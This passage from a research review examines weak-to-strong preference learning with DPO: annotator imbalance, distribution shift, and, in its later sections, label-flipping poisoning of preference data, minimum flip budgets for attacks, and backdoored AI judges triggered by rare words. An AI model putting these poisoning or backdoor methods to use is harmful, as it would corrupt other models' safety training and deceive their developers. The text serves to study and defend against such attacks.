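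This is only an analogy, however. Li and Cai's results assume squared loss and a linear learner, and they cover fine-tuning only where a linear approximation holds. Their experiments are purely synthetic. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the misfit result to the cross-entropy loss used in classification. Because the classes of strong models used in practice may not be convex, the paper studies weighted averages of several strong models, with an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

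None of these results covers a language model fully fine-tuned with DPO, whose internal representations change during training. Tao and Li, and Afzali and colleagues, ran DPO with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. LoRA restricts how the model can change, but it doesn't make the model linear.

### When more training brings the errors back

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) comes somewhat closer to DPO. Its student is a small nonlinear network trained on the logistic loss, the same function that DPO applies to differences in implicit reward. Each example contains an easy signal, a hard signal or both, along with irrelevant noise. The supervisor is a linear network that can learn only the easy signals, so it guesses at random on examples with only hard ones.

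The student can learn the hard signals from examples that contain both easy and hard signals, which the supervisor labels correctly by relying on the easy ones. It can then correct the supervisor on examples that contain only hard signals. Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the student reaches a point early in training where it predicts the true label of every training example, including those the supervisor mislabelled.

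In Oh and colleagues' simulation, the supervisor was 85.1% accurate. A student trained on 75 of its labels stayed near that level, and one trained on 2,000 surpassed it. With 20,000 labels, the student became almost perfect early on, but its accuracy then fell as training continued, often to the supervisor's level or below. Oh and colleagues attribute the decline to the mislabelled examples, which have the largest loss derivatives once the student has learned the true pattern and so begin to dominate training. This explanation matches the DPO gradient, but they do not prove the decline.

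A test on altered images of handwritten digits showed a similar but less clear pattern. With 1,000 labels the student reached 88.3% against the supervisor's 85.9%, but with 2,500 it led by only 0.7 points. The spread between runs was often more than a point, so the trend is suggestive at best. Burns and colleagues had also found that overtraining hurt performance when a strong model learned ChatGPT preferences from weak labels.

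The length of training may therefore affect how many errors the strong model inherits. Tao and Li ran DPO for one pass over the weakly labelled set, while Afzali and colleagues ran it for five, which gives a model more opportunity to fit labels that it didn't fit at first. But stopping early may not help if the errors are consistent. Oh and colleagues' supervisor is right half the time on the examples it can't handle, so its mistakes there follow no consistent pattern. An annotator trained on flipped safety labels could be wrong on nearly all safety examples, and the strong model would then learn the wrong pattern from the start.

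Tao and Li looked for signs of copying in language models. For each test prompt, they measured how similar each model's response was to the one humans had chosen, then correlated these scores between models. The scores of the strong model trained on weak labels correlated more closely with those of a strong model trained on human labels ($R^2 = 0.58$) than with those of the annotator ($R^2 = 0.49$). Tao and Li conclude that the strong model does more than imitate its annotator. The result is weak evidence for that, because the two strong models share their size and pretraining and would probably write similar responses whichever labels they learned from. An overall correlation also can't show whether the strong model copied the annotator's errors on one particular kind of prompt.

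## Imbalanced data and pairs the annotator was not trained on

An annotator can mislabel a whole kind of pair even when every human label it learned from is correct. It labels a different mix of pairs from the one it learned from, so a rule that worked in training may fail. The human-labelled set may contain too few pairs of some kind, or the annotator may have to judge responses unlike any it has seen.

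### How the mix of pairs changes the labels

In the Helpful half of HH-RLHF, people mostly prefer the response that does what the user asked. The Harmless half includes many dangerous requests, and there people often prefer the response that declines.

Suppose every pair contains one response that complies and one that declines, and that people prefer the refusal in 80% of harmless pairs and 30% of helpful ones. An annotator that can't tell the two kinds of pair apart learns a single average. If a share $m$ of its training pairs is harmless, the probability it learns that declining is better is

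$$0.8m + 0.3(1-m) = 0.3 + 0.5m$$

With equal halves this comes to 0.55, so the annotator picks the refusal every time and matches people on 80% of the harmless pairs. If harmless pairs make up 20% of the data, it falls to 0.40, so the annotator picks compliance every time and matches people on 20% of the harmless pairs. No human label has changed, and collecting more labels in the same proportions would not help.

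An annotator that recognises dangerous requests can learn a separate rule for them. Imbalance then matters only because it leaves fewer examples for one of the rules. Cutting the harmless share from 50% to 20% leaves 40% as many harmless pairs. Real annotators probably fall between these two cases.

The error here occurs because the annotator cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart, although the same limitation protected it in the earlier example of flipped safety labels.

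The problem also occurs outside preference learning. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compared weak-to-strong training with and without a distribution shift between the weak model's training data and the data it labelled. With the shift, the strong model rarely used its own capabilities as fully as it did without it.

### Changing the share of harmless pairs

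Afzali and colleagues tested imbalance by training Qwen2.5 annotators with 0.5 billion parameters on human-labelled sets in which 80%, 50% or 20% of the pairs were harmless and the rest helpful. Each annotator then labelled the same balanced set of pairs, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each annotator's labels. Since the pairs were the same, any difference between the strong models should come from the annotator. The table gives gold reward accuracy, with the change from the balanced mix in brackets.

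| Test prompts and method | 20% harmless data | 50% harmless data | 80% harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, CW-DPO | 56.1 (−4.4) | 60.5 | 61.6 (+1.1) |
| Harmless, WS-DPO | 52.2 (−4.9) | 57.1 | 59.3 (+2.2) |
| Helpful, CW-DPO | 67.1 (+3.5) | 63.6 | 60.5 (−3.1) |
| Helpful, WS-DPO | 62.4 (+3.5) | 58.9 | 54.8 (−4.1) |

With 20% harmless data, harmlessness fell by 4.4 points for CW-DPO and 4.9 for WS-DPO, while helpfulness rose by 3.5 for both. The WS-DPO model beat its own SFT version on only 52.2% of harmless prompts, so preference training did very little to improve harmlessness. The opposite imbalance gave a worse tradeoff, with harmlessness rising by 1.1 or 2.2 points and helpfulness falling by 3.1 or 4.1, depending on the method.

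A single overall score would hide nearly all of this, because the average of the harmless and helpful results varies by only about 1 point across the three mixes, whichever method is used.

Afzali and colleagues say WS-DPO has "substantially higher sensitivity" to imbalance, but the changes for the two methods differ by at most 1.1 points and are identical in one case. Differences that small are within the noise. When Afzali and colleagues split the HH-RLHF test data into three parts for other models, GRA had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 4.9 points across the parts.

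All eight changes go in the expected direction, which is fairly good evidence that imbalance matters. The evidence that confidence weighting protects against imbalance is much weaker. CW-DPO scores 2.3 to 5.7 points higher than WS-DPO in every comparison, but it already had that advantage with balanced data.

GRA may also understate the harm, because it misses anything dangerous that a strong model learned by imitating its annotator's choices before DPO.

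### A theory of mismatched groups

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out when a mismatch between the two datasets cancels a strong student's advantage over its weak teacher. In one of their examples, a model has to tell cows from camels. Most photos show cows on grass and camels in deserts, so a cow in a desert belongs to a minority group, and a model that relies on the background will mistake it for a camel.

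Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority share in the labelled data that the teacher learns from, $\eta_u$ the share in the data that it labels for the student, and $\eta_t$ the share in the test data. The right answer depends only on core features, such as the shape of the animal. The teacher's internal representation mixes these with features of the group, such as the background. The theory uses two quantities to describe that mixing:

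- $p_T$ is 1 plus the number of independent group features in the teacher's representation.
- $s$ is the separation between the groups, meaning the squared distance between their averages on those features, divided by the variance within a group. Liu and colleagues write it as $\lVert\mu_T\rVert^2/\sigma_\xi^2$.

The formulas are simplest when the student represents the groups in a way unrelated to the teacher's and has unlimited teacher-labelled data. Leaving out a common factor that shrinks as the teacher gets more labelled data, the errors are

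$$\text{teacher's error} = p_T + (\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 s$$

$$\text{student's error} = 1 + (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2 s$$

The student's gain is the difference between them:

$$\text{gain} = (p_T - 1) + (\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 s - (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2 s$$

The first term is positive because the teacher fits some of the noise in its labels through its group features, and this student can't reproduce that part. The last term is the penalty for the mismatch, which grows with the square of the difference between the two minority shares.

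The square comes from regression, where a fitted line is most reliable near the middle of the data points and gets less reliable further out. The teacher's estimates are likewise most reliable at the average of its training data, but the student learns from them at the average of a different dataset.

Liu and colleagues give a case in which the teacher's data has a minority share of 0.4, the student's has 0.1 and the test data is balanced. The gain is then

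$$(p_T - 1) + (0.1^2 - 0.3^2)\,s = (p_T - 1) - 0.08\,s$$

It reaches zero when $s = 12.5(p_T - 1)$ and is negative beyond that. If the teacher uses a single group feature, $p_T$ is 2 and the threshold is 12.5, which corresponds to group averages about 3.5 standard deviations apart. At 4 standard deviations, $s$ is 16, the teacher's error is 2.16 and the student's is 2.44. If the minority share were also 0.4 in the student's own data, the student's error would be 1. More teacher-labelled data can't close that gap, because the formula already assumes an unlimited amount.

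Balancing the data to be labelled can therefore hurt the student. In this simple case, a student whose teacher learned from data with a 10% minority share does best when its own data has the same share, even if the test data is balanced. If the two models' group features overlap, the best share for the student can differ from the teacher's.

A student can treat the groups equally and still be inaccurate. In the simple case, its error doesn't depend on $\eta_t$, so the error is the same for the majority and the minority even if the teacher learned from imbalanced data. A mismatch raises the error for both groups alike.

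The theory assumes that both models could represent the right answer perfectly and that all the error comes from noise in a limited number of labels. Under these assumptions, a teacher with enough labels would be right about both groups, whatever their proportions. More labels don't fix an annotator that can't tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones, because its errors have a different cause.

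### Tests on images and census data

Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on four image datasets with misleading associations, such as the one between waterbirds and water in the background. They formed ten teacher-student pairs for each dataset from five pretrained vision models, and trained only each model's final classifier.

Two tests gave results that fit the theory. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data increased the gain in average accuracy in 36 of 40 cases. More surprisingly, when the teacher had learned from the original data, with a minority share of 5% or less, balancing the student's data reduced that gain in 32 of 40 cases and reduced the gain on the group with the lowest accuracy in 22 of 30 cases.

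They also propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know which group an example belongs to. After the usual training, they keep only the examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on those. The retraining uses a different loss,

$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss $-\log p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. With $q = 0.7$ it never exceeds 1.43, so a few labels that the student finds very unlikely can't dominate the training.

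Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on a dataset of faces to 11.7% on a dataset of objects with altered backgrounds. On the waterbird data, retraining also helped more than the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues proposed.

When the teacher was trained on imbalanced data and labeled balanced data, most of the benefit came from selecting high-confidence examples. Using all the examples lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while returning to the ordinary loss lowered it by 1 point or less. The high-confidence examples came almost entirely from the majority group, so selecting them removed minority examples and brought the student's data closer to the mix the teacher learned from.

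Keeping only the pairs the strong model is most confident about could be a bad idea for preference data. If an annotator trained mostly on helpful pairs labels a balanced set, the strong model may be most confident about the helpful pairs. Discarding the rest would leave the model with little training on dangerous requests. An image classifier can do without minority examples because the same rule holds in both groups, so a cow on sand is still labeled a cow. With preferences the rule can change, since a refusal that is right for a dangerous request is a poor answer to an ordinary one.

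The proofs also cover regression on fixed representations, which differs considerably from running DPO on a language model. Afzali and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether the theory applies to DPO, because they changed the mix only in the human-labelled set. A direct test would have an annotator trained on 20% harmless data label a set that is also 20% harmless, and compare the result with the result from the balanced set.

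Imbalance can also make a model treat groups of people differently. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a strong model would inherit fairness from a weak one. They trained a 14-million-parameter model to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained a 410-million-parameter model on its predictions. They measured unfairness as the difference between the share of men and the share of women predicted to earn more than that.

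Pawelczyk and colleagues found that, without correction, the strong model was about as unfair as the weak one. A fairness penalty in the weak model's training made both models fairer, but the strong model was still no fairer than its supervisor. It became fairer than the weak model only when they also added the penalty to its own training, which lowered accuracy by no more than 1.5%. This was a classification task with a known attribute to correct for, but preference datasets seldom come with a label for the kind of bias they contain.

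### Pairs that the strong model writes during training

The response pairs discussed so far existed before training began. In online DPO, the strong model writes two new responses to each prompt as it trains, a reward model picks the better one, and the strong model learns from that choice immediately. The responses change as the strong model changes, so an annotator serving as the reward model judges pairs that are gradually less like the ones it was trained on.

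Afzali and colleagues tried this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the strong model. They compared their annotator with a ready-made reward model of similar size, about 0.5 billion parameters.

| GRA (%) | External reward model | Weak annotator, WS-DPO | Weak annotator, CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 85.3 | 56.3 | 55.1 |
| TL;DR | 66.9 | 44.1 | 46.2 |

The weak annotator did far worse on both datasets. On TL;DR, the trained model lost to its own SFT version more often than it won. Confidence weighting made little difference, lowering the result by 1.2 points on HH-RLHF and raising it by 2.1 on TL;DR.

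Afzali and colleagues blame the difference between the new responses and the ones in the human-labelled set. As evidence, they use a separate language model to plot each response as a point, and the new responses occupy a different region from the human-labelled ones. The explanation is plausible, but the plot can show only that the responses differ, not that the annotator judges the new ones badly.

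The labeller's size can't explain the gap, but its training might. The external model did not learn from the annotator's human-labelled set, and it may be a better judge or more similar to the gold reward model used for scoring. A direct test of the explanation would be to have people label a sample of the new pairs and compare the disagreement rate with the rate on old pairs.

The comparison between online and offline training may use the wrong offline figures. In it, Afzali and colleagues give the offline CW-DPO results for this 3-billion-parameter model as 61.3 on HH-RLHF and 56.6 on TL;DR, but elsewhere in the paper they give 73.3 and 62.7. The lower figures are identical to those for a different strong model, OPT with 13 billion parameters, so they look like a copying mistake. If the higher figures are right, online training lowered the results by 18.2 points on HH-RLHF and 16.5 on TL;DR,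 rather than 6.2 and 10.4.

Online training could also make an annotator's mistakes build on each other. If the annotator overrates responses that sound confident, the strong model learns to write more of them, and the annotator then has to compare two confident responses. It may have learned very little about such pairs in training. In offline training the pairs are fixed, so changes in the strong model can't affect which pairs the annotator labels.

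Afzali and colleagues suggest updating the annotator continually as the strong model changes. If the updates needed new human labels, they would reduce the savings that make a weak annotator attractive.

### Moving from one preference dataset to another

An annotator may also have to label pairs from a different source, where the kinds of prompt and the standards for a better response differ. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how well preferences learned from one dataset carry over to another with the same general aim. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. For each dataset, they trained a small reward model on half of the training data with its original labels, used it to label the other half, and trained a larger reward model on those labels. They then tested both models on all three datasets of the same type, with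 three runs for each result.

The strong model here is a reward model that scores responses, and it learns from the annotator's probabilities instead of a single winner for each pair. The annotator labels pairs from the dataset it was trained on, so the data shifts only at test time. But the annotator's accuracy on the other datasets indicates how well it would label pairs from them.

The table gives the helpfulness results for a Llama annotator with 1 billion parameters and a strong model with 8 billion. Each cell shows the annotator's agreement with the original labels, followed by the strong model's.

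| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 69.5 / 72.6 | 64.3 / 68.9 | 65.5 / 70.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | 53.0 / 54.4 | 74.0 / 75.7 | 63.9 / 68.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.1 / 62.7 | 64.5 / 70.3 | 74.9 / 76.7 |

The annotator trained on HelpSteer3 agreed with 74.0% of the labels on that dataset but only 53.0% on Anthropic Helpful, which is close to guessing. The strong model trained on the annotator's labels beat the annotator on HelpSteer3 but did hardly any better than it on Anthropic Helpful. Someone who tested only on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs would have concluded that the training worked. When trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels instead, the same strong model reached 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, 6.6 points higher than with the annotator's labels.

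The datasets differ in many ways, so Le and colleagues don't attribute the failures to any one difference. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The Anthropic labels are simple choices between two responses, HelpSteer3's are graded preferences from several people, and UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4.

An annotator trained on a different dataset can label pairs more accurately than one trained on the dataset being labeled. An annotator trained on RAIL, a harmlessness dataset, matched 93.6% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, another harmlessness dataset. The annotator trained on PKU-SafeRLHF matched 85.9%.

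Averaged over both model families and all six datasets, the strong models scored 6.37 points lower on an unfamiliar dataset than a model of the same size trained on that dataset's original labels. Most of this loss came from the change of dataset, since strong models trained on original labels from their source dataset still scored 5.22 points lower. Training on the annotator's labels instead added the other 1.15 points. The loss varied widely between pairs of datasets, as the 6.6 points lost on Anthropic Helpful show.

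Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels pulls the strong model away from general knowledge it gained in pretraining and towards quirks of one dataset. Their method, ANCHOR, limits this by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{weak labels}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$$

The penalty compares the strong model with a frozen copy from before the training. For each token in a response, it takes the squared distance between the two models' final-layer representations. It averages these distances over the tokens, then adds the averages for the two responses in the pair. $\lambda$ controls how strongly the penalty keeps the model's representations close to the copy's. The frozen copy is needed only during training, which takes about 14% longer with the penalty.

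In the worst case in the table, from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, ANCHOR raised the strong model's agreement from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same as training on the original labels. On average, it cut the loss due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, and the total gap on unfamiliar datasets from 6.37 to 5.45. Compared with three other methods on improvement over the annotator, it was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons across familiar and unfamiliar data.

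Other ways of keeping the model close to its starting point also helped. Going from HelpSteer3 to UltraFeedback, a penalty on changes to the model's weights, instead of its representations, improved on the annotator by 9.0 points, compared with 7.9 for ANCHOR. On Anthropic Helpful, the improvement was 4.2 points, compared with 8.2 for ANCHOR. The best value of $\lambda$ was the smallest of the three that Le and colleagues tried, so an even weaker penalty might work better.

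They also used the Llama reward models to pick the best of four responses in UltraFeedback, which is closer to how people use reward models in practice. Models trained with ANCHOR picked the right response 2.2 points more often than models trained ordinarily on weak labels, averaged over three source datasets. They did not test ANCHOR in DPO, where the strong model writes responses instead of scoring them and where staying close to the pretrained model might have other effects.

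ANCHOR also failed in one important case, with Qwen models going from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful. It lowered the strong model's agreement to 56.8%, compared with 59.4% for both the annotator and ordinary training on its labels. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to didn't fix this. Better labels wouldn't have fixed it either, since the same Qwen model reached only 58.4% when it learned from the original HelpSteer3 labels.

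## Poisoned human labels and a more harmful strong model

Poisoning, unlike imbalance, adds deliberately wrong labels, and an attacker can choose pairs where the wrong answer is harmful. Afzali and colleagues tested whether a strong model becomes more harmful when these labels can affect it only through the weak annotator.

### Corrupted safety pairs in a helpfulness dataset

In their scenario, a developer collects human labels to build a helpful model. The human-labelled set contains correctly labelled pairs from the Helpful half of HH-RLHF, plus some pairs from the Harmless half in which the harmful response is labelled "chosen". The attacker picks these Harmless pairs and sets their labels, but can't alter either model or the pairs the annotator will label later.

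A Qwen2.5 annotator with 0.5 billion parameters learned from this mixture and then labelled new pairs of both kinds. If the experiment used the paper's usual split, the annotator learned from about 10,500 helpful pairs and labelled about 24,400 helpful pairs and 7,500 safety pairs. A 7-billion-parameter model then trained on those labels. The table gives the larger model's gold reward accuracy (GRA) on prompts from the Harmless test data.

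| Poisoning ratio | GRA with CW-DPO (%) | GRA with WS-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69.3 | 70.1 |
| 10% | 67.1 | 66.0 |
| 15% | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| 20% | 65.1 | 62.2 |

Both methods get worse with each increase in poisoning. Between 5% and 20% poisoning, CW-DPO loses 4.2 points and WS-DPO loses 7.9. Confidence weighting seems to have reduced the loss, perhaps because the annotator had lower confidence in the labels it got wrong. However, WS-DPO was 0.8 points ahead at the lowest poisoning level.

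Afzali and colleagues also compared the annotator's choices on the roughly 7,500 safety pairs with the human labels, using three random seeds at each poisoning level. The annotator disagreed with these labels more as the poisoning ratio rose, because it chose the harmful response more often. Its mistakes are the obvious explanation for the strong model's decline, since the strong model was never trained on corrupted human labels.

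### Why the size of the effect is uncertain

The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. At every poisoning ratio, all the safety labels in the human-labelled set were wrong, because the only safety pairs in it were the corrupted ones. A ratio of 5% therefore does not mean that 5% of the safety labels were wrong. Raising the ratio gave the annotator more examples of the wrong rule and no correct ones.

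The earlier derivation showed that reversing a preference takes wrong labels on just over half the pairs of the affected kind, and this experiment exceeds that share even at 5% poisoning. It therefore gives little evidence about a dataset with thousands of correct safety labels, which might outweigh the same few hundred corrupted ones. The experiment better represents the case of a developer who collects only helpfulness data and doesn't notice that someone has added some safety pairs.

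The ratio's denominator is also unclear. If it is the whole human-labelled set, 5% means about 550 corrupted pairs and 20% means about 2,600. If it is the full Harmless training data, they mean about 1,800 and 7,200, so an attacker could have to corrupt three times as many pairs.

The table has no unpoisoned row, so we can't tell how much damage the first 5% did. Even with that row, we couldn't separate the effect of wrong safety labels from the effect of having no correct ones, because an annotator trained only on helpfulness might already favour responses that comply with dangerous requests. Separating the two would take another control, in which the annotator is trained on the same safety pairs with the right labels.

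The paper's imbalance experiment can't serve as a baseline for the poisoning experiment. The two used different mixes of pairs to train the strong model and different comparison models, so their GRA figures aren't on the same scale. In the imbalance experiment, the same two sizes of Qwen model, with correct labels and 20% harmless data, reached a harmlessness GRA of 56.1 with CW-DPO and 52.2 with WS-DPO. In the poisoning experiment, with 20% poisoning, they reached 65.1 and 62.2. Comparing these figures directly would wrongly suggest that incorrect safety labels improved harmlessness by about 10 points.

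Afzali and colleagues are also unclear about how they chose the corrupted pairs. They write that they took examples where "the reward model strongly prefers the harmful response" and then flipped the labels. If the original labels agreed with the reward model, flipping them would mark the harmless response as chosen, the opposite of the attack they describe. They may have meant pairs where the reward model strongly prefers the harmless response. Those pairs would be clear-cut, and corrupting randomly chosen pairs instead might do less damage. But if the reward model did prefer the harmful responses, these may have been better written or more informative, and the annotator may have learned to favor those qualities more than harmfulness itself.

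GRA stays well above 50 throughout. Even at 20% poisoning, the strong model's responses beat those of its own SFT version on 62% to 65% of harmlessness prompts. By this measure, preference training still improved the model, but by less than it did with less poisoning. "More harmful" can therefore only mean more harmful than a model trained with less poisoning. Even that is an inference, because a general reward model scored the responses and nobody counted dangerous answers.

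As in the imbalance experiment, GRA may understate the harm, because the SFT version it compares against was itself trained to imitate the annotator's choices. Using the same comparison model at every poisoning level would avoid this problem.

Finally, each strong model comes from a single training run, and the three seeds apply only to the annotator's disagreement rate. Chance could explain much of CW-DPO's total fall of 4.2 points, which is smaller than some of the spreads between parts of the test data in the paper's other experiments. WS-DPO's fall is harder to attribute to chance. Under both methods, the four scores also run in order from highest to lowest, which would have a 1 in 24 chance of happening for each method if poisoning had no effect. The two results are not fully independent, though, because both annotators learned from the same kind of poisoned data.

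Afzali and colleagues give no helpfulness scores for the poisoned models. Those scores matter because the developer in their scenario cares about helpfulness and would probably test for it. If helpfulness held up while safety got worse, those tests would not detect the attack.

### Poisoning preference data directly

An attacker who can alter the strong model's own preference data doesn't need an annotator to pass the errors on. In 2024, Pathmanathan and colleagues reported that poisoning about 0.5% of the data could be enough to make a model trained with DPO behave harmfully. That is a tenth of the smallest amount that Afzali and colleagues tried in the annotator experiment, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the amount needed to reach a chosen level of harm and the second is only the lowest amount tested.

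More recent work asks how small a budget could be in principle. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider a malicious annotator who can change labels but not the prompts or responses. They start with a reward model that describes each response by $n$ fixed features and learns one weight for each. Let $\Delta\phi_i$ be the difference in features between the two responses in pair $i$, $\theta_i$ the probability that the label favours the first response, and $w$ the learned weights. Training stops when

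$$\sum_i \sigma(w \cdot \Delta\phi_i)\,\Delta\phi_i = \sum_i \theta_i\,\Delta\phi_i$$

The labels appear only on the right-hand side, which consists of $n$ totals, so any two sets of labels with the same totals produce the same reward model. When there are many more pairs than features, many sets of labels have the same totals, and some differ from the honest labels in far fewer places than others. An attack that seems to require changing many labels may therefore be possible with fewer changes.

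Kusaka and colleagues tested this on an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model write longer responses. They looked for equivalent attacks that flip fewer labels, then trained whole language models with DPO, although the theory covers only fixed features. The number of flips fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the model, on HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs) and by 8% to 13% on PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs). It did not fall on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, because the models had more features than there were training pairs.

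The attacks that flipped fewer labels were sometimes less effective. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the original attack made responses 55% longer on average, while the smaller one made them 27% longer and still needed about 5,600 flipped labels, or 3.5% of the dataset. The attacks aimed only to change response length, so these tests don't measure how many flipped labels it would take to make a model harmful.

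One of their theoretical results is that if one model's features include all of another's, steering the first model to a given target takes at least as many label flips as steering the second. Small models usually have fewer features, which suggests that a weak annotator could take fewer flips to poison than a large reward model trained on the same labels. The result holds only for targets that both models can represent, so it doesn't cover a special rule for safety pairs if the annotator can't recognise them.

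### How much one flipped label can do

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) derive limits for DPO itself, again in a simplified version where the model's features are fixed. They start from the observation that flipping a label changes the DPO gradient by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far.

In the earlier bleach and ammonia example, a correct label pushed the model towards the warning with strength 0.12, and a wrong label pushed it towards the instructions with strength 0.88. Flipping the label removes the first push and adds the second, a total change of 1. The total would also be 1 if the model were undecided, because both strengths would be 0.5. In a real language model the strengths still add up to 1, but the direction of the push changes as the model learns, so the result is no longer exact.

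Suppose an attacker wants to move the model to particular settings. The clean data would pull it away from them, and we can write the strength of that pull as $G$. Each flip cancels at most $2\beta$ of the pull, where $\beta$ is DPO's penalty strength and no response's feature vector is longer than 1. The attacker therefore needs at least

$$\frac{G}{2\beta}$$

flips to hit the target exactly. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a pull of 40, no attack with fewer than 200 flips can work. In this version of DPO the loss is a sum over pairs, so doubling the dataset with similar pairs roughly doubles $G$, and the minimum number of flips doubles with it. The share of labels that an attacker must corrupt stays about the same.

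Yang and colleagues describe earlier theoretical work on attackers who add new pairs instead of changing old labels. In that work too, the number of poisoned pairs has to grow in proportion to the dataset.

The minimum is optimistic from the attacker's point of view, because it assumes that every flip pushes in exactly the right direction. Yang and colleagues also give a limit that takes the directions into account. Let $B$ be the largest effect of any single flip and $\mu$ the greatest similarity between the effects of two flips, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for the same direction. Then $K$ flips together can move the gradient by no more than

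$$B\sqrt{K + \mu K(K-1)}$$

With 100 flips, this is $10B$ if the effects are unrelated, about $46B$ if their similarity is 0.2, and $100B$ if they all point in the same direction. Flips with similar effects reinforce each other, so errors concentrated on one kind of pair are much more dangerous than scattered ones. If the target is beyond what this formula allows, no choice of $K$ labels will reach it.

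The paper's experiments are much less informative about how many labels a real attacker would need to flip. Yang and colleagues used small samples from a dataset of Reddit answers and flipped 7 of 50 labels (14%) in one test and 10 of 401 (2.5%) in another. They made each target by flipping a known set of labels, so they knew in advance that an attack of that size could succeed. The tests show that their methods can often find the right labels, but not that flipping 2.5% of labels would be enough to reach a target that an attacker actually wanted.

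### From hundreds of corrupted labels to thousands of wrong ones

In direct poisoning, each corrupted label puts one wrong example in the strong model's data. With a weak annotator, this one-to-one match no longer holds, because the annotator learns a rule from its training labels and applies it to every pair it labels.

Suppose an attacker adds 550 corrupted safety pairs to the human-labelled set, and the annotator then labels 7,500 clean safety pairs, roughly the numbers in the experiment at 5% poisoning. Suppose also that the corruption raises the annotator's error rate on safety pairs from 35% to 60%. These error rates are invented for illustration. If $k$ is the number of corrupted labels, $n$ the number of safety pairs to be labelled, and $d_0$ and $d_1$ the error rates before and after, the number of extra wrong labels per corrupted one is

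$$\frac{n(d_1 - d_0)}{k} = \frac{7{,}500 \times 0.25}{550} \approx 3.4$$

The 550 corrupted labels led to 1,875 additional wrong ones. If the developer used the same annotator on 75,000 safety pairs, it would produce 18,750 additional wrong labels, or about 34 for every label the attacker corrupted.

The share of safety pairs with wrong labels is 60% in both cases, so the larger number is less alarming than it looks. A model that learns from 60% wrong labels will tend to learn the wrong preference whether there are 7,500 pairs or 75,000, although more pairs let it learn that preference more firmly. But poisoning the annotator takes the attacker far fewer changes. Causing the 18,750 extra errors directly would take 18,750 changes to the strong model's data, while the annotator causes them with the original 550. If the same annotator labels more datasets, the attack spreads to those too.

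A weak annotator can also reduce the number of errors that reach the strong model. If the same 550 corrupted pairs are mixed with 10,000 correctly labelled safety pairs, they make up about 5% of the safety labels. The annotator may average them out and pass on almost no extra errors. If the attacker had put the pairs directly into the strong model's data, all 550 would still be there.

A weak annotator can amplify labelling errors or filter them out, depending mainly on how many correct labels of the same kind it learns from. Afzali and colleagues tested only the case where it learns from no such correct labels. To find out which effect is stronger in practice, researchers would have to put the same corrupted pairs into the human-labelled set in one run and directly into the strong model's data in another.

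### Judges with a hidden trigger

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' responses, and a weak annotator is a small, specialised one. Research on corrupted judges shows how much different kinds of access help an attacker.

*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors, which are hidden rules that take effect only when a particular signal, the trigger, appears. The backdoored judge behaves more or less normally unless a response contains the trigger, in which case it gives that response a high score. The attacker also controls the model being judged and trains it to include the trigger in everything it writes.

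They poisoned 10% of the training data for judges built on Mistral-7B, under three levels of attacker access. The table gives results for a rare-word trigger. One judge scored single responses from 1 to 5, and another chose between the attacker's response and another model's.

| What the attacker controls | Average score, before and after | Top scores after poisoning | Wins in paired comparisons, before and after |
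|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.25% | 18.8% → 31.2% |
| Text and labels, on random examples | 1.35 → 2.96 | 25.0% | 27.5% → 25.0% |
| Text, labels and choice of examples | 1.51 → 4.90 | 93.8% | 22.5% → 95.0% |

With full access, the attacker got nearly perfect scores for responses that deserved about 1.5. When the attacker could choose which examples to corrupt, poisoning only 1% of the data gave 81.2% of the attacker's responses the top score. Tong and colleagues compare this scenario to sabotage by an insider or a developer unknowingly downloading a poisoned model.

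The middle row is closer to the case of a malicious crowd worker, and its results are mixed. The scoring judge was clearly affected, giving the top score 85% of the time when the trigger was based on writing style. But the judge that compared pairs, which does the same job as a weak annotator, favoured the attacker no more often than before. Its agreement with GPT-4o-mini on normal responses also fell from 78.75% to 43.8%, so a routine check would probably have revealed the problem. With only 80 test prompts, small differences in the table could be due to chance.

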